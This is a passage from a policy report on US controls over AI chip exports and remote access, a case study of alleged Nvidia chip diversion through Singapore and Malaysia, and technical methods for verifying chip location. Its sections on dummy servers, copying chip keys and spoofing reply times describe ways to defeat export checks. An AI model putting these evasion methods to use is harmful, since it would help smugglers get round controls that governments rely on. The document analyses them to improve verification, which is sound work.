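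The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence for all five countries, but BIS had enforced that requirement only for certain country groups and for companies based in restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule as restoring the earlier requirements for those country groups and adding the five countries.

An exporter does not need a licence if the recipient has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. The exporter must instead report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month, according to National Law Review. The report lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

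If an American cloud company received 2,000 H100 chips at a data centre in Malaysia in March, BIS would learn of the delivery by the first business day of April and could add about 31.7 million TPP to its running total for the country. BIS would have no chance to object before the chips arrived. It would also have to ask for more information before checking the racks, because serial numbers are not among the details that National Law Review lists.

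The exemption rests on the idea that US authorities can punish an American parent for what a foreign subsidiary does. That idea is plausible, and the exemption lets officials concentrate on buyers over whom they have less power. But American ownership does not show that a data centre is secure or that its tenants are honest.

BIS reviews other applications case by case, considering how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government that wants faster approval for its companies therefore has a reason to cooperate, but no guarantee that cooperation will be enough.

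BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These threats may lead to more visits and investigations, but they could also discourage governments from reporting diversions they discover. A system that depends on shared evidence should distinguish between a country that exposes smuggling and one that ignores it.

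The UAE is not among the five. In July, BIS kept the UAE's licence requirement for the most powerful chips by continuing to enforce the old worldwide rule for that country. BIS later repealed the rule, which could have removed the requirement altogether because the UAE belongs to a favoured group. Holland & Knight report that the November rule therefore names the UAE as needing a licence, except in transactions that involve only approved entities.

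### When a rented chip needs a licence

The November rule sets a licence threshold of 12 million TPP for remote access by companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including the UAE. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will exceed it, and a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

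At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100 chips reach the threshold. Because the limit is on total processing power, that number falls as chips improve. If each chip had 60,000 TPP, 200 would be enough.

Twelve million TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second. A training run at 40 per cent of that speed would need about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A restricted company could do substantial work below the American threshold but would struggle to train the largest models in a reasonable time.

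TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A data centre that rented out 700 H100 chips for a full year would provide 6.1 million chip-hours and stay under the limit, while one that rented out 800 for a day would provide 19,200 chip-hours and, on a plain reading, exceed it. To measure how much computing a customer had used, inspectors would need records of time as well as capacity.

Operators cannot stay under the limit just by splitting one cluster between buildings. Holland & Knight explain that the rule combines data centres that are connected to work as a single pool. Two linked sites that each give a Chinese company 400 H100 chips would together supply about 12.7 million TPP. If the sites were unconnected, each would be counted separately at half that amount, and one supplier might have no way of knowing about the other. The distinction makes technical sense because a large training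 run needs chips that communicate quickly, while many smaller jobs can run on separate sites.

The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are, who owns or controls them, and what work they do for others. The control would still apply if a developer with no Chinese owner rented the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The seller of a server could therefore be responsible for learning about a customer several contracts away.

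The law firms differ on what happens when information is missing. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. National Law Review calls the missing information a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. On the second reading, the exporter might be able to resolve it with evidence from other sources. Either way, a buyer can no longer easily secure a sale by refusing to answer, which is an improvement on a system that relies only on what the buyer volunteers.

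If a data centre crosses the threshold after delivery, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must apply to BIS. Data centres that were above the threshold before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. A foreign operator could ignore this threat for a while if it had all the chips it needed, but not if it planned to buy the next generation.

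The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which select products or posts for users. An operator relying on the exemption must file a report. Checking the claim would require reliable records of the jobs run on the chips, since the same chips can also train language models.

The new data-centre control still applies to companies in the UAE approved on the July list. According to the Federal Register, approval does not override separate restrictions on end uses and end users, and this control belongs to that part of the regulations. A supplier could send 10,000 chips to G42 without a licence, but would need one if it knew that G42 would rent 1,000 H100 chips to a Chinese company.

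### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS had previously advised that providing computing power to a customer was not an export, and that the export rules therefore did not apply. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress had described that bill as an expansion of the bureau's authority.

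BIS can answer that the November rule regulates chips, and that the use of a chip has long affected whether an exporter needs a licence. This argument is strongest before a sale and weaker when a data centre that already owns the chips changes its customers, because no hardware then moves. If a court accepted the objection, the United States might keep its control over new shipments but lose much of its control over later rentals.

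There is a separate dispute over whether the existing rules already covered remote use of chips. Since November 2023 the rules have required a licence for chips that are "for an entity" based in a restricted country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this applies to such companies' foreign offices. In November 2026 the bureau also claimed that the words had always covered chips in a third country if a company based in a restricted country was the only or main remote user, with more than half of the total compute.

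That older test can cover rentals below the new threshold. If a data centre has 600 H100 chips and rents 400 to a Chinese company, the rental is only about 6.3 million TPP, but the older test, as BIS now reads it, covers it because the company has two-thirds of the site's compute. If a site has 10,000 H100 chips and rents out 1,000, the company has only a tenth of the compute, but the new threshold covers the rental because it is about 15.8 million TPP.

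National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim that the restriction had always existed, since many companies had understood renting to be lawful. BIS still wants companies that, under its interpretation, broke the rule to disclose their violations. Some may do so to reduce a penalty, but others may stop keeping detailed customer records if those records seem likely to expose them for conduct they thought was legal. That would hurt verification, which depends on these records.

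BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. BIS still has to review the applications and monitor compliance, and an agency with doubts about a rule may be slow to assign its limited staff to enforcing it.

### How bilateral these arrangements are

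The UAE arrangement can arguably be called bilateral because two governments negotiated the May 2025 deal over a defined subject, and the July rule cites that deal as the basis for easier access to chips. The two governments also achieved more together than either would have alone. The UAE has tightened its trade controls over the years and works with an American officer on its territory, and in return it received better treatment for chips and a wide range of other goods.

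The 2024 programme was also partly bilateral. BIS would consider an operator only if a government gave assurances, which could have made that government answerable for what happened at the site. Even the rules for the five countries leave room for bargaining, because BIS considers those countries' export controls and cooperation.

But the United States controls how all these systems operate. BIS or the Commerce Secretary decides who may receive chips, and BIS can let an approval lapse. The published rules do not give the UAE a vote on additions to the list or a way to appeal a removal. They also do not require BIS to notify the UAE government of each shipment, so the UAE could host a large cluster without receiving the evidence needed to police it. The United States introduced the July rule without a public comment period and can amend it without the UAE's formal consent.

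Some of this inequality arises because the United States controls much of the technology and the UAE wants to buy it, so identical duties would make little sense. Australia's uranium agreements are unequal too, but their published terms require the partner government to account for the material. A comparable chip agreement would require the UAE to keep a register of chips, visit the sites and report discrepancies, and would set out what both governments must do if chips disappeared.

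The November controls on the five countries are closer to unilateral licensing. Those countries' governments can improve their companies' chances of getting a licence by cooperating, but BIS imposed the requirement and will judge whether the cooperation is good enough. The worldwide rule on remote access is even more unilateral, since it places duties on companies in countries that may have agreed to nothing.

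"Licensing with another state's assent" therefore describes the UAE arrangement better than "bilateral verification" does. The political bargain is between two states, but the published checks are between one state and a set of companies. The deadline for G42 and Core42 fits this reading. The United States was willing to supply these two foreign companies but did not fully trust them, so it asked them to become American rather than asking the UAE to guarantee them.

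## A case report: AI chips moving through Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia are two of the five countries that the US rule of November 2026 singles out for diversion risk. They are neighbours on good terms, and each has an export control law. Many technology companies trade and send invoices through Singapore, while Malaysia has attracted much of the region's data centre construction.

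The most prominent case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, partly to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect that the company diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US and Singaporean investigations were still open in late November 2026.

### Fraud charges instead of export charges

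In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 places and arrested nine people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud. They allege that in 2024 two of them falsely assured a server supplier that the equipment would not go to unauthorised parties, and that in 2023 the third lied about who would receive hardware. The article links the servers to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, but the charges it describes concern what the men told suppliers.

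Singapore's export law covers United Nations sanctions and goods on lists that follow multilateral agreements, according to Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025). The government does not enforce another country's unilateral controls, so breaking an American chip rule is not in itself an offence in Singapore, though lying to a supplier or to customs can be.

A fraud charge lets prosecutors prove that a buyer lied about the customer without proving where the servers ended up. But they need evidence of what the buyer told the supplier, and the supplier may be abroad. A buyer who didn't lie would escape the charge even if the chips went to China.

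Singapore charged four individuals and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The total rose to five individuals and six companies with the charges announced in the Singapore Police Force's 13 November notice, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

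### Two investigations of one company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Singapore opened an investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

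In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. On 24 June BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* quotes American officials describing an "on-site, in-person" check made jointly with Singaporean officers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes it as a voluntary BIS check and says Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport.

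The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows whether anyone counted chips. The check probably took place at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, while the servers under investigation had gone to Malaysia. A check in Singapore could have produced useful testimony and documents, but not proof of whether the servers were still in Malaysia.

Singapore also says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from the check. By then Singapore had been investigating the company for about four months, and the American investigation had begun the previous year. Earlier contact might have helped both sides, since the Americans could get Nvidia's sales records and Singapore had the export declarations.

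Singapore still had difficulty getting information about Supermicro, an American server supplier, after the check. It says the company cooperated only to a limited extent. On 7 July 2025 Singapore's police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help with the company, and from September they repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry said that by November 2026 Singapore had received "limited information or assistance". The Justice Department was by then leading its own criminal investigation, which may have made it reluctant to share evidence.

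In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Supermicro's records might have changed or confirmed that decision.

The public allegations against Megaspeed come largely from a *New York Times* investigation of October 2025. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the investigation claimed that the company spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. These accusations are very different, because only re-export necessarily moves the chips across a border. In December Megaspeed replied that there was no evidence of illegal transfers,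 and Nvidia said an internal review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. Nvidia had by then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but it also had a commercial interest in finding that the chips it had already sold were not diverted.

### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

While Singapore was asking for American help, Malaysia introduced a control on powerful AI chips that leave or pass through the country. Its trade ministry, MITI, announced it on 14 July 2025 in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* gives the date as July 2026, but The Jakarta Post printed the same story with the correct year.

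It is unclear who must notify the ministry, because its announcement is broader than the legal text. Suppose a firm in Malaysia wants to sell 100 used H100 chips to a bank in Indonesia. According to the announcement, all exports of powerful US-origin chips need a permit, including this one. But the legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), requires at least 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction or that the deal includes people involved with such weapons. An ordinary bank would raise no such suspicion, so the firm would not have to give notice.

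MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* is broader still. It requires any exporter whose chip meets the technical specification to submit a form 30 days ahead, and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The main threshold is 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's rating, so the bank's supplier would have to submit the form.

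*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm note by Rahmat Lim, interprets the Directive narrowly and leaves open whether the ministry will require notice in every case. It also points out that the Directive applies to chips from any country, although the announcement mentions only American ones.

The narrow reading leaves a large gap, because a trader sending chips to a commercial AI developer in Shanghai could truthfully deny any connection with such weapons. This gap may be why The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported on 1 December, more than a year after the Directive took effect, that Malaysia lacked specific laws to stop physical re-exports of chips.

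An exporter applying for a permit must attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, so the Malaysian permit depends partly on an American decision. The form has spaces for the chip model, quantity, end user, route and carrier, but none for serial numbers. The rule covers Malaysia's free trade zones and applies even when the goods are only changing ships. A company that intentionally breaks it can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), which is small compared with $2 billion of chips. An individual can also go to prison for up to ten years.

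The rule does not cover imports. Malaysia requires no licence to bring in AI chips, so a buyer who says the chips will stay in the country gives the ministry no advance notice. Customs officers can search import declarations afterwards, but nobody prepares a list of serial numbers to check if the chips leave.

### The governments' accounts in November 2026

Press reports about Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive brought the case back into the news in November 2026, and all three governments soon gave public accounts of it.

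Malaysia's statements were the hardest to reconcile. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Two days later he said he could not see which law to use against a company that bought chips for its own data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The same day, he acknowledged that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA, which cited the national news agency.

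On 13 November his ministry denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported any imported chips and, if so, whether this was lawful. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described the visits as regular monitoring. The next day the home minister disclosed that police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit point or worked through local proxy companies. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that he would not say whether the police had found evidence.

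These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because the police could investigate smuggling in general without naming Speedmatrix. But a foreign official who asked the trade ministry on 10 November would have got a misleading answer. Under the OECD waste rules, an exporter knows which national authority handles notices. A chip agreement would need a similar contact point, with access to police and customs files.

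It is also unclear who asked Malaysia for help. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Singapore says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions". It may have approached Malaysia informally, or it may not have counted Malaysia as one of those jurisdictions. A standard request form with a deadline for replies would have prevented this uncertainty.

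None of the three governments has mentioned a standing arrangement for verifying chip transfers, although police or customs officers may have private channels. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore and the United States discussed Megaspeed in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking. On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two governments were working out a mechanism to share information and let America "do its own enforcement". The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* also reports him saying that Singapore had not received all the information it had requested. The two countries were still designing the mechanism 17 months after their officers met at Megaspeed, so they almost certainly had nothing comparable before.

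The day before Wong spoke, the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled American goods to listed companies, and the department will probably refuse it. The department cited a risk of diversion, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

The affair also gave Malaysia a reason to want better verification. Bankers told *The Straits Times* that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. An importing state cares if suspicion cuts off chips and loans for everyone, even if it does not care where a particular chip ends up. Malaysia has since told operators that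 use advanced chips to follow the new US rules, which goes further than Singapore, which expects companies to take foreign controls into account.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan and the limits of electricity data

On 12 November Johari announced that Malaysia would legally require data centres to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are running. The digital ministry expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

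The duty would cover only chips under US export controls. Operators would not have to report ordinary graphics cards, but officials would have to trust each operator's classification of its chips or check it themselves.

Johari admitted that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Malaysian rules had never required operators to disclose their customers, and most operators had promised to keep their identities confidential. About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates, but the government has no figures of its own to check them against.

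Many data centre operators may not know how many chips are on their premises or who is using them remotely. In a colocation data centre, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling and can read the electricity meter, but tenants bring their own servers. Speedmatrix was such a tenant, importing its own equipment for use in rented space, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). The duty to report should therefore fall on the tenant as well as the landlord.

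Measuring a site's electricity use cannot replace counting its chips. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.4 kilowatts when idle. A site using 8 megawatts could then have 8,000 busy chips, 20,000 idle chips, or 10,000 chips with two-thirds of them busy. If the owner of those 10,000 chips sold 1,000 and kept 81 per cent of the rest busy instead of 67 per cent, the site's electricity use would not change. Chip numbers are even harder to estimate at real sites, which mix different chip models with storage and other equipment.

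The Vanguard USA cites a similar judgement by *Tom's Hardware* that it is "virtually impossible" to determine the number of chips from power consumption alone. The same article notes that Johari had not said whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

A meter reading can still show that a declaration is implausible. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would draw at least 4 megawatts if they were all switched on. If the site drew only 2 megawatts, the owner would have to explain whether chips were switched off or gone. Inspectors can therefore use electricity records to decide inexpensively which sites to visit first.

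### One server rack from Taiwan to Shanghai

The clearest example yet of how diversion might work is a single server rack. Bloomberg reported on 27 November that a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang had installed a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China. It had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, said it had traced the numbers to a customer in Malaysia that received the equipment in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

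Gigabyte did not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed had ever bought from it, so the rack's connection to Megaspeed is unproven. The documents concerned financing, and a borrower could list equipment located elsewhere. But a match between those documents and the manufacturer's records is strong evidence, and Gigabyte took it seriously enough to ask its customer for an explanation.

The table follows the rack and marks where cooperation between governments could have helped.

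| Stage | Safeguard or record at the time | What cooperation could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Taiwan | Export permits and the buyer's promise not to divert, according to Gigabyte | A notice telling Malaysia to expect 72 chips at a named address |
| Enters Malaysia | No import licence, only a customs declaration | A match with Taiwan's export record, to confirm arrival |
| Should be at the buyer's site | No duty to report the chips | A joint visit to see whether the rack was there |
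| Leaves Malaysia | A form, if the exporter submitted one | A check of serial numbers, if the exporter declared the rack honestly |
| Reaches Shanghai | Chinese records | Very little, unless China took part |

Advance notice of shipments would have been the easiest improvement. Malaysia knew so little about arrivals that on 30 November, the day Gigabyte made its statement, Johari was urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. Taiwan could have sent this notice because Gigabyte had the customer's name and the serial numbers.

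The rack could have left Malaysia within days of arriving, so a joint visit might not have stopped the diversion. But an inspector who found the rack missing could have asked Gigabyte to stop supplying the customer. Gigabyte believes it later sent that customer further small shipments, and a visit in the first few weeks might have prevented some of them.

Matching customs records would have helped only if the smuggler had been careless enough to declare the rack truthfully on leaving Malaysia, since customs could then have compared its serial numbers with the original notice. If the smuggler had labelled it as ordinary office equipment, both countries' records could have agreed and still been false, and only opening the crate would have revealed the chips.

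An agreement between Singapore and Malaysia might have missed this rack, because nothing suggests that it passed through Singapore. The servers in Singapore's investigation did pass through Singapore, and their supplier was American. To trace both routes, at least Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States would have to exchange records, and the United States would have to answer requests as well as make them.

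The case shows that serial numbers can connect a chip in one country with a buyer in another within days once somebody compares the records. It can't show that an agreement would have worked, because none was in place. It also can't be used to estimate how many of the chips entering Malaysia go on to China. The rack became known only because somebody used it to raise money and reporters obtained the documents, and diverted chips that nobody pledged to a lender would not have produced such documents.

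### Chips that stay where they are

None of these measures would catch a company that imports chips legally, keeps them in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese customer, because the notices and customs records would be accurate and any visit would confirm that the chips were still there.

Landlords in Malaysia have begun to act against Megaspeed anyway. Bridge Data Centres removed the company from its Malaysian sites in February 2026. In late November DayOne, a Singapore company that leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, told its lenders that it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. Both depend on banks or investors who fear American penalties, which gives them a stronger reason to investigate their tenants than any Malaysian reporting duty has so far.

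Ending a lease may stop a questionable rental, but it also forces the chips to move. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, 18 megawatts could supply as many as 18,000 H100-class chips, though Speedmatrix may have installed far fewer. The lease should end by late February 2027. To avoid having to search for the chips once the building is empty, Malaysian and American officials could record the serial numbers before the servers leave DayOne's building and check them again at the next address.

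## Technical evidence on counting and locating chips

Officials would need a list, permission to enter and perhaps a few days to record the serial numbers of Speedmatrix's chips before the chips leave DayOne's building. Inspectors already count other goods this way. Checking from another country that the chips have stayed at their next address is a newer problem, and engineers have tested solutions only on a small scale.

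### Counting a sample

Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. Inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Each missing chip has a 97 per cent chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 100 stay out is about 0.97 to the power of 100, or slightly under 5 per cent, so the inspectors discover at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time.

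The share of chips missing matters more than the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, a random check of 300 would still have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap if 1,000 were missing. But if the owner of 10,000 chips had sold only ten, the same check would find a gap about 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to check nearly 2,600 chips to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Four visits, each with a fresh sample of 300, would raise it to about 70 per cent. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes smuggled shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000. Random checks should catch large diversions, but a patient owner could sell a few chips from each of many sites.

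A chip on the list may be missing because it broke and was replaced, not because it was sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is uncertain, but at a site with 10,000 chips it would mean about 45 replacements a year. If nobody updated the list for a year, a check of 300 chips would find at least one missing because of a replacement about three-quarters of the time. The operator should therefore report each replacement and keep the broken chip or the manufacturer's receipt for it. Otherwise, an owner could sell 45 working chips a year and claim that they had failed.

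Someone also has to maintain a record of the chips. US licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that they do not show what is on a site today, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. They propose a central register of serial numbers and owners, which would ideally include re-exports from third countries. BIS would need help from foreign governments to track those. A small group of states could provide that help by recording every chip that arrives, leaves or is scrapped, and by matching one member's departures with another's arrivals.

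An inspector who finds all 300 chips still learns nothing about undeclared sites. The one modest exception is that an inspector can tell when a company's only declared building is too small to hold the very large number of chips it is known to have bought. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip were tracked from the factory, states would have to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of an agreement. Two states that control none of the factories would have to keep searching.

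### Dummy servers, seals and cameras

The sampling arithmetic holds only if an inspector can recognise a real chip. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to Supermicro set up non-working replica servers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. The replicas had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have recorded every server as present.

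Inspectors can detect dummy chips by switching the machines on and asking the chips to prove their identity. A modern AI chip does this by signing a message with a secret cryptographic key it holds, a process called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and using attestation for confirmation. Inspectors should still ask a large sample of chips to sign. If 100 of 10,000 chips were convincing dummies and inspectors asked only 60 chips to sign, they would catch the fraud about 45 per cent of the time.

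Nuclear inspectors use seals to avoid repeating measurements, but seals would be less useful in a busy data centre. Ten thousand chips fill about 140 racks of 72 chips each, and replacing 45 chips a year could break the seals on up to 45 of those racks, not counting repairs to fans or cables. Seals would work better on crates in a warehouse, or on servers being moved between buildings with different landlords.

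Inspectors have long used cameras in other fields. The IAEA uses surveillance cameras in housings designed to reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors once watched Iraqi missile-engine test stands through remote-controlled cameras. For chips, an auditor could watch fixed cameras or direct a staff member carrying a camera through the building. The main new danger is real-time AI-generated video, so the auditor should ask for unscripted actions, such as opening a particular rack. Suitable equipment may be hard to buy. Avellar and Grunewald found that IAEA-grade cameras are not on general sale, and they could not confirm that the best commercial model they examined stamps its footage with the place and time.

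Avellar and Grunewald also suggest recalling chips at random. BIS would name serial numbers, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They rate this method as highly effective, although nobody currently uses it for export checks. That rating seems generous for a small recall. If BIS recalled 20 of the 10,000 chips, it would have an 18 per cent chance of naming at least one of the 100 that the owner had sold, and two days might be long enough to fly a single chip back from southern China.

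### What a reply time proves

Locating a chip by signal delay requires no site visit. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the time between sending the number and receiving the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The number changes every time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

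Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The calculation is:

maximum distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's answer takes 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because cables bend, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

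An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre between a landmark server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least about 38 milliseconds. If a chip that should be in Malaysia replies to that server in 10 milliseconds, it is not in Shanghai, provided that its key has not been copied.

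Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so the strict limit on a chip's distance for a 10-millisecond round trip is 1,500 kilometres. Some systems instead estimate distance from typical internet speeds, which gives a smaller circle but is less secure. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with a faster-than-typical private connection could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

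With several landmarks, a verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake satellite positioning signals and that a data centre's walls often block them.

### Why neighbours are the hard case

An error of one millisecond in the round-trip time changes the estimated distance by about 100 kilometres. Johor Bahru, the capital of the Malaysian state of Johor, is only about 25 kilometres from central Singapore, and light takes a quarter of a millisecond to go there and back through fibre. A small delay in one router could therefore hide which country a chip is in.

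How much a location error matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If the purpose is to keep chips out of China, an error of 100 kilometres is harmless in Johor. In Hanoi, about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, the same error could affect whether a chip is judged to be in China. Singapore and Malaysia could not rely on distant landmarks to police transfers between themselves.

Placing landmarks closer to the chips would make location checks more accurate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies sites near a controlled border as ones that might need unusual accuracy, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a very close landmark could provide it. But the time a chip takes to sign also limits accuracy. If signing takes one millisecond, the upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark cannot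 fall below 100 kilometres, even if the two are side by side. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but this is safe only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster.

Whoever controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. In an agreement between two states, each would probably want its own landmark in the other's territory, so they would have to negotiate access to a few small rooms instead of every data centre.

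### Field tests

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used reply times to compare a rented cloud chip's true site with 11 false ones around the world. The result was encouraging but coarse. The reply times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones, but not the other two. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one had a wrong address on file and seemed to show a signal travelling faster than light. The analysis excluded this point because it disagreed with the rest. An agreement that relied on only three or four measuring points would have much less protection against such a mistake.

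*BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes an earlier service that identified locations to within 100 kilometres over much of the area it covered. The service was designed to cope with participants who misreport delays. However, it located internet addresses, and a chip can leave Johor while its address stays there.

For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 but give no figure for its accuracy. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with knowledge of Google's operations who said the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips. Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so its tracking does not have to work against an owner who is trying to hide chips. The evidence still lacks a public trial in which one team hides working AI chips and another tries to locate them.

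### Protecting the key

The reply time locates whatever device signs the answer. If a smuggler could copy a chip's key into a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer would answer every question on time while the chip worked in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart consider key theft the main security problem with locating chips remotely, and think the method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

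*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Tee and Happel suggest that an attacker might extract the chip's key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope, but they do not report doing so with an Nvidia chip. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat the attack 10,000 times. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, uses this argument to defend software checks as a cheap deterrent, especially against large projects. The argument is a good one when the attacker is a smuggling ring, but a government with its own laboratories might find a cheaper way to extract the keys.

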